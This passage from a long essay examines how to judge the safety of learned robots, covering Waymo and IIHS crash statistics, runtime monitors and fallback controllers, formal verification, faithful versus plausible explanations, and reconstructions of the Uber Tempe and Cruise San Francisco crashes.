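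Injuries are far more common than deaths, so they give a clearer result. On the same page, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three crashes instead of an expected 58. Crashes with any reported injury were down 82%, as were crashes in which an airbag went off. Only seven crashes injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The improvement was smallest in rear-end crashes, with 88 injury crashes compared with an expected 169. This is consistent with other drivers running into Waymo's cars. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 of the more serious crashes and found that many involved bad mistakes by other drivers.

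Waymo benefits from these figures, but an independent study supports them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers excluded duplicate reports and small scrapes that an ordinary driver would not report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction in all crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers' in Austin, where there were few crashes to count. The two studies agree closely on injuries, which is good evidence because the teams filtered the crashes differently.

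Waymo's injury rate may be low partly because many of its cars have nobody inside to hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo now drives nearly half its miles without a passenger. Waymo answers that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injuries. That reply is convincing, but time of day remains a problem because crash rates are generally higher late at night and the mileage data for human drivers don't show when they drove.

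None of this applies to other companies. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other operator disclosed its driverless mileage. Tesla announced in December 2026 that its robotaxis had passed 10 million miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that the company did not say whether the total included supervised driving. Even if every mile was driverless and nobody died, 10 million miles would only rule out a death rate above 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human average.

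### Rare events, new cities, new software and single missions

A fleet can have a good average safety record and still respond badly to uncommon situations. Suppose a situation such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light arises once in 10 million miles. A fleet that has driven 300 million miles would have met it about 30 times. Even if the cars handled it properly every time, their true failure rate in that situation could be as high as 9.5%. Waymo had a recall over chains and gates, and trouble with school buses, while its overall injury record was far better than that of human drivers.

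Developers can stage rare events in a simulator. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such tests do much to make up for the small number of fatal crashes in real driving data. But a simulator can only test situations that someone thought to include, and Waymo's were crashes that human drivers had got into, while a learned policy may have different weaknesses.

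New surroundings cause a similar difficulty. Quartz (2026) mentions analysts' concern that Waymo's figures come only from city roads the company had already mapped, and the cities in the data get hardly any snow. In October 2026, Waymo expanded its service by nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026). These included Nashville, Orlando and San Diego, none of which appears in the crash comparisons.

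Atlanta, the latest city in the comparisons, gives some idea of how fast a local safety record builds up. Over 8.6 million miles there, Waymo had about seven injury crashes, while human drivers would have had 56. This is strong evidence that its safety carried over from other cities. Waymo also had no serious-injury crashes, which it lists as a 100% reduction. But human drivers would have had only about two over that distance, and a fleet no safer than they are would have had about a 15% chance of having none. Waymo needs to drive many more miles in Atlanta to show whether it reduces serious-injury crashes there too.

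Software updates are a deeper problem because they change the system that the record describes. Old trials of aspirin still apply because the molecule hasn't changed, but Waymo's 271 million miles span many software releases. The company combines them because dividing them would leave too little data for each release, and it points out that researchers have done the same with automatic braking systems from different manufacturers. The combined record is reasonable for judging whether robotaxis have been good for road safety so far, but it's weaker evidence about the release on the road today. A release in service for a month would cover about 17 million miles, and even if nobody died in that time, its true death rate could be as high as 18 per 100 million miles.

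Companies have some evidence about each new release from the start. Waymo tests every candidate before it goes into service, and most updates probably change little, but it's hard to be sure of that with a neural network. If an engineer changes a braking rule in a modular planner, a colleague can see which situations the rule applies to. Retraining, however, adjusts parameters throughout the network, so an update meant to improve behaviour near school buses could also alter how the car treats cyclists. A company that repairs its software promptly therefore has only a short record for the version in use.

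A spacecraft may have no track record. After one success in one attempt, the formula still allows a failure rate of up to 95%. Engineers test the parts thousands of times and simulate the rest, but the simulation has to be accurate. The inquiry into the Schiaparelli lander found that its parachute models had predicted much gentler rotation than the lander experienced, so no amount of testing with those models would have revealed the fault.

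### Safe distances

Safeguards don't depend on a long record. A runtime monitor, for example, is a separate system that checks a robot's behavior while it works and raises an alarm or triggers a fallback, such as an emergency stop. If the monitor blocks every dangerous command, it may not matter why the network issued one.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed the best-known rules of this kind in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They call them Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One rule sets the smallest safe gap between a car and the vehicle ahead:

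$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The formula covers the worst case, in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at $b_{\max}$. The rear car takes $\rho$ seconds to respond, speeds up at a rate $a$ during that time, and then brakes at only $b_{\min}$. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's.

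Take two cars travelling at 15 metres per second, or 54 km/h. Let the response time be half a second, the acceleration 3 metres per second squared, the rear car's braking 5 and the front car's 8:

$$d_{\min} = 7.5 + 0.4 + 27.2 - 14.1 = 21.0 \text{ metres}$$

If the network proposes a trajectory that would leave a smaller gap, the monitor brakes. Other rules deal with cutting in, right of way and blocked views. As long as the assumptions hold, the rear car can't run into the front car, whatever the network proposes. This is a stronger assurance than any number of test miles could give, because it covers every case that fits the formula, including untested ones. The monitor doesn't protect the car from being hit from behind.

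Even if the mathematics is sound, the guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the figures the monitor receives from the learned perception system. Suppose that system reports that the vehicle ahead is moving at 15 metres per second when it is stationary. The monitor accepts a gap of 21 metres, but with $v_f = 0$ the formula requires 35 metres. If the car discovers the error only when it is 21 metres away and then responds as the formula assumes, it hits the stationary vehicle at about 43 km/h. If perception misses the vehicle altogether, the monitor cannot calculate a safe gap.

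Mobileye guards against perception errors by using separate systems, one with cameras and another with radar and lidar. If each misses a vehicle once in 10,000 times and their errors are independent, both will miss it once in 100 million times. But independence is hard to establish. Heavy rain affects both cameras and lidar, and both systems' networks may miss overturned lorries if their training data included none. To find such shared errors, engineers have to test both systems on the same unusual scenes or learn what each responds to.

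### Fallback controllers and proofs

A safe-distance rule identifies a dangerous command, but something else must then take over. Lui Sha (2001) described a general solution, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A complicated controller normally runs the robot, with a simple, thoroughly checked one in reserve. Engineers work out which situations the simple controller can always recover from. Many times a second, a monitor checks whether the next command could take the robot outside those situations and, if so, switches to the simple controller.

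A surgical tool might move at 20 millimetres per second towards a boundary that engineers have drawn around an artery, while a monitor checks it every hundredth of a second. If the tool can slow down at 1,000 millimetres per second squared, it travels 0.2 millimetres between checks and another 0.2 while stopping, so the monitor must start braking the tool no later than 0.4 millimetres from the boundary. The tool would travel 5 millimetres in the time a surgeon takes to react. But if a learned model has placed the artery 2 millimetres too far away, the tool stops 2 millimetres past where it should. Wrong positions were also the main problem in the injury reports about TruDi, the navigation system for sinus surgery.

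A fallback also needs a safe state to put the machine in. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a fail-safe as a car's ability to bring itself to a safe stop when its main system fails and no driver is there to take over. Stopping is usually safe on a quiet street but may not be in the fast lane of a motorway, and a surgical robot should not freeze while a vessel is bleeding. A safeguard can also cause an accident, as happened when ispace's lander rejected a correct radar reading because it looked like a fault.

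Formal verification proves that software obeys a rule for every input within a stated range. For example, a single unit in a network might compute $y = 0.8x_1 - 0.5x_2$, where $x_1$ lies between 4 and 6 and $x_2$ between 0 and 2. The smallest possible output is $0.8 \times 4 - 0.5 \times 2 = 2.2$, which proves that $y$ always exceeds 2 without testing every combination of inputs. Verification software calculates such limits layer by layer, using the limits from one layer to find those for the next.

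In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of real networks from an experimental system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 internal units and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. The team proved, for example, that within certain input ranges a network would never advise the aircraft to carry on when another was directly ahead.

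Verification methods have since handled larger networks, but they still need an exact definition of the situations a rule covers. The aircraft networks received numbers with a clear meaning, so the team could define "directly ahead" in terms of those numbers. To prove that a network using camera images always brakes when a pedestrian is in the road, someone would first have to define mathematically which images show a pedestrian. People train neural networks for this task because they can't write that definition. Verification is therefore most useful for the parts of a robot that work with measured quantities, such as planners and fallback controllers, and least useful for the perception systems that supply their inputs.

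Temel correctly objects that runtime checks and backup controllers detect when a system breaks a limit but don't explain why. This matters less than it may seem, because a safeguard that stops the car has already prevented the harm. Explanations are most valuable for the errors that safeguards miss.

### Where the objection succeeds

A long record is better evidence than any explanation when deciding whether a fleet should be on the road. Someone choosing between a Waymo and a human driver in Phoenix, where the company has driven 92 million miles, needs to know the injury rates. Knowing how the network represents cyclists would not change the choice. London's comparison with drugs works well here because the harm is common enough to count and the conditions are fairly stable.

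Safeguards can also replace explanation where they can measure the danger directly and the robot can stop safely. Halting a rover whenever its tilt passes a limit guards against a bad climbing decision, whether or not its operators understand the decision. Compensation doesn't require an explanation either, since a law can make the operator pay for every injury its cars cause.

Learned decisions are harder to correct without an explanation. When a car drives past a stopped school bus, engineers can add similar scenes to the training data and retrain the network until the car stops in all of them. But if the network had been relying on the bus's yellow paint, the new version might pass every test and still drive past a white bus. Engineers would be slow to discover this from crash records, because a car can drive past many stopped buses before a child steps into its path.

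People can therefore sometimes predict, repair or answer for an error without knowing the reason for it. But without the reason, engineers cannot foresee errors that are too rare or too new to appear in the record, and they cannot be confident that a repair has removed the fault as well as its known examples. This supports giving explanations to the people who build and check these machines much more than it supports giving them to passengers. The explanations must also be faithful, because engineers who believed a plausible but false story about the school bus would repair the wrong thing.

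## What an explanation must deliver, and to whom

An engineer repairing a learned policy, a court and an injured pedestrian may all ask why a car did what it did, but they need different answers. Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, when a woman carrying a large wooden board steps onto a crossing 18 metres ahead. The car normally starts braking 0.3 seconds after someone steps out, which would stop it about 8 metres short of her. This time it starts after 1.4 seconds, hits her at about 24 km/h and breaks her leg.

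### Explanation, interpretability and transparency

Writers on AI use these three words loosely. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025), a guide from two international standards bodies, acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field.

Transparency is how much a company discloses. The car's developer would be transparent if it handed over the log of the collision, its test results, a list of its training data and the network's weights. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Publishing a network's weights, as NVIDIA has done, makes it more transparent but doesn't make it interpretable. An explanation answers a particular question, such as why the car braked late.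 The answer might be that its detector classified the woman as a fixed object for more than a second. Engineers can sometimes find such an answer by experiment, even if the network itself isn't interpretable.

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard with a stricter definition of transparency. Information counts only if it is honest, bears on the causes of the behaviour and comes in a form its recipient can understand. Under this definition, publishing billions of weights would not make the developer transparent to the injured woman.

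A justification argues that a decision was good, as Miller notes, but doesn't necessarily describe how the system reached it. Suppose the car had braked on time, but only because of a van beyond the woman. "Cars must give way to pedestrians" would justify the braking without explaining it. A March 2025 draft of the ISO/IEC guide counts a justification as an explanation if people can understand it. That definition is too broad for a machine that can injure people, because an engineer given this justification would learn about traffic rules rather than about the network.

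### Why this rather than that

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from the social sciences. He concludes that people mostly ask why something happened instead of something else, usually something they had expected. His example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "Because she was hot" will satisfy someone who expected her to leave the door closed, but not someone who expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls what happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil.

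The late stop has several possible foils too. An engineer may ask why the car braked after 1.4 seconds rather than 0.3. The detector mistook the woman for a fixed object. A witness may ask why the car braked late when an oncoming driver braked on time. That driver had noticed her legs below the board. Her husband may ask why the car stopped for her on Monday but not on Tuesday. She wasn't carrying the board on Monday. Each answer is true but would leave the other two questions open.

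A contrast also makes the answer shorter. A complete account of the late stop would include the friction of the road, the pressure in the brakes and every recording in the training data. Most of this would have been the same if the car had stopped on time, so an explanation of the delay can leave it out. Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber deny that every why-question has a foil, arguing that a curious person may just want the unbroken chain of causes. An accident investigator may want the same, at least until it is clear which cause matters.

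People often leave the foil unsaid, which lets whoever answers choose a convenient one. The developer could tell the woman that the car hit her, rather than any of the hundreds of other people who used the crossing that day, because she was carrying a board. That is true, but it makes the board sound like the problem. She wanted to know why the car hit her instead of stopping, as it should have. It didn't stop because its detector could not recognise people behind large objects and nobody had tested for this.

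A log alone can't answer a contrastive question. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) uses a ladder of causal reasoning with three rungs, called seeing, doing and imagining. It puts "Why did I do this instead of that?" on the top rung, because answering it means working out what would have happened in a situation that never arose. The log shows only that the board and the late braking occurred together. To find out whether the board mattered, engineers can edit it out of the recording, run the software again and see whether the car brakes on time. This is a counterfactual test, which changes one thing to see whether the decision changes. In this respect, a neural network is easier to question than a human driver, who would remember the woman from the first encounter.

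### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against confusing plausible explanations, which convince people, with faithful ones, which accurately describe how the model reached its decision. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with convincing but false reasons for it. People can't detect the problem by reading the explanation, because they would need to know how the model worked, and then they wouldn't need an explanation.

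An unfaithful explanation can be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine software that highlights the words on which its answer supposedly depended, but actually highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. These highlights would help users tell right answers from wrong ones, although they have nothing to do with how the model works. Someone supervising a car could use a signal like this as a warning, but it would mislead an engineer looking for a fault.

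Miller suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to get people to act in a positive way. That is hard to accept for a robot that can injure someone. If a supervisor believes that a car brakes for people when it actually brakes for painted stripes, they will relax on streets without stripes, where the car is dangerous.

If a model writes its reason before it acts, there is a precise way to say what faithfulness requires. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, define it by what happens when someone overwrites the reason. Let $o$ be the sensor data, $z$ the stated reason and $a$ the action. With a single reason, their condition becomes

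$$p(a \mid do(z = z'),\, o) = p(a \mid z')$$

The expression $do(z = z')$ means replacing the model's reason with another one, $z'$. The left side gives the probability of each action after this replacement. The sensor data do not appear on the right side, so they must not affect the action once the reason is fixed. If someone changes "keep to the lane" to "turn right", the car has to plan a right turn, even if the camera images suggest going straight.

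Taken literally, this standard is very demanding. The sentence "yield to the pedestrian" doesn't specify how many metres away she is, so a car that braked based on that sentence alone would brake badly. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is strong and that training a model directly for this kind of faithfulness is generally impractical. A more workable condition would be that the reason determines whether the car brakes, while the images may still determine how hard.

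Checking that the reason fits the action is much easier, but it isn't enough. Suppose one network brakes whenever it detects painted stripes. A second network receives only that decision and writes "braking for a pedestrian" if the car brakes and "road clear" if it doesn't.

| Scene | Action | Stated reason | Does the reason fit the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on a striped crossing | Brakes | Braking for a pedestrian | Yes |
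| Empty road without stripes | Drives on | Road clear | Yes |
| Empty striped crossing | Brakes | Braking for a pedestrian | Yes |
| Person crossing where there are no stripes | Drives on | Road clear | Yes |

The text matches the action every time, but overwriting it would not change the action, because the car has already chosen it. A developer whose recordings contained only the first two scenes would also find that the text matched the road. Foutter and colleagues point out more generally that a faithful policy will produce consistent reasons, but so can a policy that computes its action without using them.

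Many explanations come after the decision, so there is no reason to overwrite. Testers can instead change the part of the input that the explanation names. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare several such tests and show that they can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Let $s(x)$ be the strength of a model's decision to brake for the image $x$, and $R$ the part of the image that supposedly mattered. One test keeps only $R$ and deletes everything else, while another deletes only $R$:

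$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(\text{only } R), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(\text{all but } R)$$

A faithful explanation should have a low value for sufficiency and a high value for comprehensiveness. Suppose that the strength $s(x)$ is 0.95. It is 0.90 with only a pedestrian left in the image and 0.10 with only the road surface, so the pedestrian is the better explanation by sufficiency (0.05 against 0.85). Deleting the pedestrian lowers the strength only to 0.80, because a stopped van is also in the way, whereas deleting the road lowers it to 0.30. The road is therefore the better explanation by comprehensiveness (0.65 against 0.15). But an image without a road is so unusual that the network's response to it may mean little. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to justify their choice of test by how they intend to use the explanation. An engineer who wants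 to know whether the car would have braked without the pedestrian should remove the pedestrian and leave a realistic street behind.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation of a complex model will be perfectly faithful, since an explanation has to be simpler than the model. They propose measuring the degree of faithfulness separately for different kinds of input. A developer might find, for example, that a car's action followed an overwritten reason in 95 of 100 daytime scenes but in only 60 of 100 at night. This would be far more useful than knowing only that the explanations had failed a pass-or-fail test.

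### Four explanations of one late stop

The draft standard that Winfield and colleagues describe lists five groups who need explanations: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds technicians and experts in the field where the robot works. Four people with an interest in the late stop show how much these needs differ.

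An engineer at the developer wants to find the fault and correct it. A useful explanation would be:

> The detector listed the woman as a fixed object for 1.1 seconds, which delayed the braking by the same amount. The board covered most of her outline. The car braked on time in all 20 reruns with the board edited out of the recording, and in 19 of 20 with the board left in but the label changed by hand to "pedestrian". We haven't tested umbrellas, prams or large boxes.

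Other signals inside the network could also have caused the delay, so the second experiment changes only the label and shows that the label caused most of it. From the last sentence, the engineer learns where the same fault may appear next.

The person supervising the car, from the driver's seat or a control room, has to decide whether to step in. At 10 metres per second the car covers the 18 metres in 1.8 seconds, and people read roughly four words a second. There is time for this at most:

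> Object at crossing, possibly a person.

A tone and a flashing outline on the screen would be quicker, but the supervisor would probably still react too late. The more useful explanation comes before the journey: "This car may be slow to recognise people carrying large objects." The draft standard includes one function that answers users who ask "what would you do if …?" and another for "why did you just do that?" The first is more useful to a supervisor because it gives them a chance to prepare.

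An accident investigator has more time and less reason to trust the developer, and needs an account that other people can check:

> The woman stepped off the kerb at 0.0 seconds. The object list labelled her a fixed object from 0.2 to 1.3 seconds, although the video shows her legs moving. The car began braking at 1.4 seconds and hit her at 1.9 seconds. The brakes and cameras were working. We repeated the developer's reruns on the stored recording and got the same results. We don't yet know whether earlier software had this fault.

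Winfield and colleagues set out five levels of what a robot should provide for such an investigation. The lowest is a recording of its surroundings, and the second is a log of its sensor data and movements. The third is a log in a standard format that includes its main decisions, the fourth adds the reasons for those decisions, and the fifth adds tools for displaying it all. The fourth level is a problem for a learned policy because the logged reasons may be text that had no influence on the car. The investigator may then be worse off than with the third level, which at least contains nothing false.

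The woman wants to know whether the car could have avoided her, whether she did anything wrong and whether the same thing will happen to somebody else:

> The car should have stopped for you. Its software couldn't recognise a person behind a large board, so it braked about a second too late. If it had recognised you at once, it would have stopped about eight metres from you. We had never tested it with people carrying large objects. Our cars will drive more slowly near crossings until we have fixed this.

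Someone injured by a robot can't check any of this herself and has to rely on the investigator. The draft standard does little for her directly, because its levels for bystanders mainly require the machine to identify itself as autonomous and to give warnings and information about the data it collects. Its levels for investigators and lawyers may help her indirectly.

### Six requirements and their conflicts

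The four explanations draw on the same facts, and together they suggest six requirements.

| Requirement | What it means | A way to fail it after the late stop |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Naming what in fact produced the decision | Blaming a wet road when the car is just as late on a dry one |
| The right contrast | Answering the comparison the person has in mind | Telling the woman how she differed from other pedestrians |
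| Stated uncertainty | Making clear how sure the answer is and what nobody has tested | Presenting 19 reruns out of 20 as proof |
| Delivery in time | Arriving while the person can still use it | Alerting the supervisor after the impact |
| Suitable detail | Including what the person can use and leaving out the rest | Sending the supervisor the engineer's report |
| Coverage of what the system failed to see | Including people and things missing from the system's own records | Mentioning a fixed object but no woman |

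Coverage is probably the hardest of these to achieve. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues argue in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* that automated vehicles should be able to explain what they have "seen", done and might do. After the late stop, a faithful account of what the car had "seen" would include a fixed object but no pedestrian. The missing information has to come from elsewhere, such as the raw video, a second sensor or statistics on how often the detector misses people. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) suggests, using the example of a pedestrian on a crosswalk, that safety engineers may want to monitor the probability of such a miss while the car is driving.

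*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the American standards agency NIST, includes a related principle that a system should recognise when it is outside the conditions it was designed for or when its answer is unreliable. The report's example is software that detects a bird in a blurred photograph but reports that it can't identify the species. This helps when the model has some sign that its answer may be unreliable, but a detector that confidently classifies a woman as a fixed object has no such sign.

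The requirements also conflict with each other. The engineer's explanation is about 70 words long and takes about 18 seconds to read. In that time the car would travel 180 metres, ten times the distance to the woman. Phillips and colleagues contrast a tornado warning, which tells people to act and gives almost no reasons, with a debugging report that an expert may study at length; each suits its purpose. In *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, Sakai and Nagai (2021) add that a robot that explained all its actions in full would overwhelm its user, and that a disaster response team may have no time for explanations at all.

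Speed also conflicts with faithfulness. The engineer's reruns could take hours, so nobody can run them for a warning that has to appear within a fraction of a second. The developer has to test in advance whether such warnings are reliable, and the supervisor has to trust those tests.

Uncertainty is hard to convey briefly. Miller reports that people find causes more satisfying than statistics, so "63% pedestrian" may be a poor warning even if the figure is right. "Possibly a person, partly covered" gives a cause for the doubt and takes about a second to read. Winfield and colleagues warn that explanations may also cause harm by revealing private information, weakening security or making people overconfident in the machine.

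A developer can ease some of these conflicts by keeping one detailed record and using it to write a shorter account for each person. A short account may leave things out, as long as it doesn't contradict the full record.

### The surgeon and the mission controller

Suppose a robot removing a gallbladder pauses before it clips a duct. The surgeon wants to know why it chose this duct rather than the main bile duct nearby, because clipping the wrong one can do lasting damage. The surgeon would understand an outline on the video faster than a paragraph. It has to be the same outline that will guide the robot's instrument, since a tidier one drawn for display might look plausible without showing what the robot is acting on. The robot could also have picked the right duct for a bad reason, such as the position of another instrument, and then pick the wrong one in the next patient. The display should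 give the uncertainty in millimetres and mark where fat or blood blocks the camera's view. The surgeon can spend half a minute on this, move tissue aside and look again, so more detail can follow on request.

A mission controller whose Mars rover has stopped short of its target will ask why it stopped there rather than driving on. A parked rover can usually wait, so the explanation is limited less by the controller's time than by how much data the rover can send. The rover should first send a brief reason with the few images and readings behind it, and keep the rest until the controller asks. Engineers can then feed the same data into a copy of the software on Earth and change one thing at a time, which makes faithfulness easier to test than during surgery. Coverage is harder than in surgery, where the surgeon can look for what the robot missed. Apart from pictures taken from orbit, the controller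 knows the ground ahead only through the rover's own sensors. A shadow that hides a rock from the rover's cameras also hides it from the controller, so the explanation has to include a map of the ground that the cameras couldn't show.

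## Finding the cause of a failure and settling responsibility

When a robot injures someone, engineers have to repair it, and a court or insurer may have to decide who pays. Advocates of explanation argue that neither job can be done properly without knowing why the learned policy acted as it did. Official documents describe three American cases in enough detail to test this claim: Uber's fatal crash in Tempe in 2018, a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in 2023, and Waymo's trouble with school buses since 2025.

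### Uber in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a woman pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. An Uber test car was driving itself toward her at 45 mph, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, obtained a summary of the car's data from Uber and a playback of what its sensors had recorded. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* uses them to reconstruct the last few seconds:

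| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
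| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The wrong label did not have to be fatal, since a car should also brake for a bicycle crossing its path. The software's response each time the label changed was the greater problem.

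To predict where an object is going, software needs at least two of its positions. An object at $x_1$ at time $t_1$ and at $x_2$ at time $t_2$ has the velocity

$$v = \frac{x_2 - x_1}{t_2 - t_1}$$

Whenever an object's label changed, Uber's software stopped using the object's earlier positions. With only one position, the software could not calculate a velocity, so it predicted that the object would stay where it was. If the label then stayed the same for a moment, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane like other traffic. The planner therefore kept receiving a new object that was standing still or moving along the next lane, while the woman walked steadily towards the car.

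The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid her within its braking limits. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking because it worried about false alarms. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gently. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

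The NTSB could establish all this without interpreting a neural network. The log contained the labels and predicted paths, and Uber's engineers could read and change the rules for the pause and for discarding old positions. After the crash, Uber removed the pause and changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed.

The log does not show why the label kept changing. Uber could partly work around this, because software that stores an object's past positions can cope with an unstable label. This supports the objection that engineers can repair a system without understanding its learned parts. They could do so here because the learned label passed through ordinary code that they understood.

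With an end-to-end model, the log would have contained the sensor data and a planned path that barely changed. Investigators could have shown that the sensors detected the woman for more than five seconds and that the car did not brake for her, but they would have found no labels and no rule about old positions. Engineers could have added recordings of people crossing between junctions and retrained the network, but they would not have known whether its weakness was with pedestrians, bicycles or anything that moves sideways.

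### From a log to a cause

Before the impact in Tempe, the software changed its label for the woman and discarded her earlier positions, the pause delayed braking, and the operator was looking down. A log shows the order of these events, but to find out how much each one mattered, someone has to work out what would have happened without it.

NTSB's figures allow a rough calculation. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 43 mph, or 19.2 metres per second. It could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but the braking could increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Without the pause, its speed after $t$ seconds would have been

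$$v(t) = 19.2 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 5 \times t^2$$

At that rate the car would have reached her after a little over 1.2 seconds, at about 34 mph instead of 39. So removing the pause alone would have made the crash only slightly less violent.

After the crash, Uber also let the braking build up four times as fast. That change alone would have made no difference in Tempe, because the pause kept the brakes off, but the two changes together would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

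Even with the old, slow build-up, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph. If the software had recognised the danger 88 metres away, the car could have stopped with more than half that distance to spare. The failure to predict her path was therefore a much bigger cause than the pause, although both appear in the same log.

The NTSB asked Uber what difference its changes would have made. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software and reported that the new version correctly classified the woman 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before that impact.

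This is decent evidence that the repair works in this scene, though Uber ran the test itself. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the new version differed from the old one in many ways. To find the cause, engineers need counterfactual tests that change only one part of the software or of the recorded scene.

Replays are most reliable up to the moment when the new decision departs from the old one, because the recorded images fit only the path that the car actually took. If the software brakes in the replay, it needs images from further back on the road. A simulator can generate them, but someone has to guess how other people would have reacted to the braking. Models that start from random numbers, such as Alpamayo-R1's action decoder, also need many reruns, because one different result may be due to chance.

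Engineers can replay a recorded scene with an end-to-end model too, and the simplest thing to change is the scene itself. If they removed the bicycle and the car then braked for the woman, they would know that the bicycle mattered, but not how it affected the decision. In Uber's system, the engineers could also test the rule that discarded old positions, which told them what to rewrite.

### Cruise in San Francisco

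On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman crossed a San Francisco street against the signal. She passed through the lane of a driverless car run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, and stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car. That car ran over her and stopped, then set off again with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

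Cruise commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis from the engineering firm Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines their timelines:

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7.7 before | The software predicts that the woman will cross the car's lane; the car keeps accelerating |
| 4.8 before | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan fit a collision, but the software does not consider one |
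| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| 2.0 before | The software loses track of her, then picks her up only intermittently |
| 0.78 before | She enters the car's lane 21.5 feet ahead |
| 0.25 before | The software sends steering and braking commands because something occupies the road |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software records a side impact |
| 1.78 after | The car stops |
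| 1.83 after | It sets off again to pull over |
| 8.8 after | It stops for good |

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed with NHTSA, traced the dragging to the car's Collision Detection Subsystem, which decides after a crash whether the car should stay where it is or pull over. The subsystem had classified the impact as coming from the side, so the car pulled over. Cruise later acknowledged that a map error had contributed, because the software had failed to recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

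One wrong value in a readable record thus accounted for most of what the car did over the next seven seconds. Cruise changed the subsystem and reported that a car with the new software would have stayed still. It took Cruise about three weeks of searching old driving data and running simulations to work out when else the fault could occur. Even when the cause of one accident is known, finding out where else it could cause a failure can take much longer.

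The first impact is harder to explain. A learned component had predicted that the woman would be out of the way before the car arrived, and she did leave its lane in time. The log contains the prediction, but not what the network based it on. It also doesn't fully show why the software lost track of her when another car had just hit her a few feet away. Koopman points out that the autonomous car's own body hid much of her from the lidar just before impact, but the tracking had begun to fail almost two seconds earlier. Exponent found no hardware or software failure.

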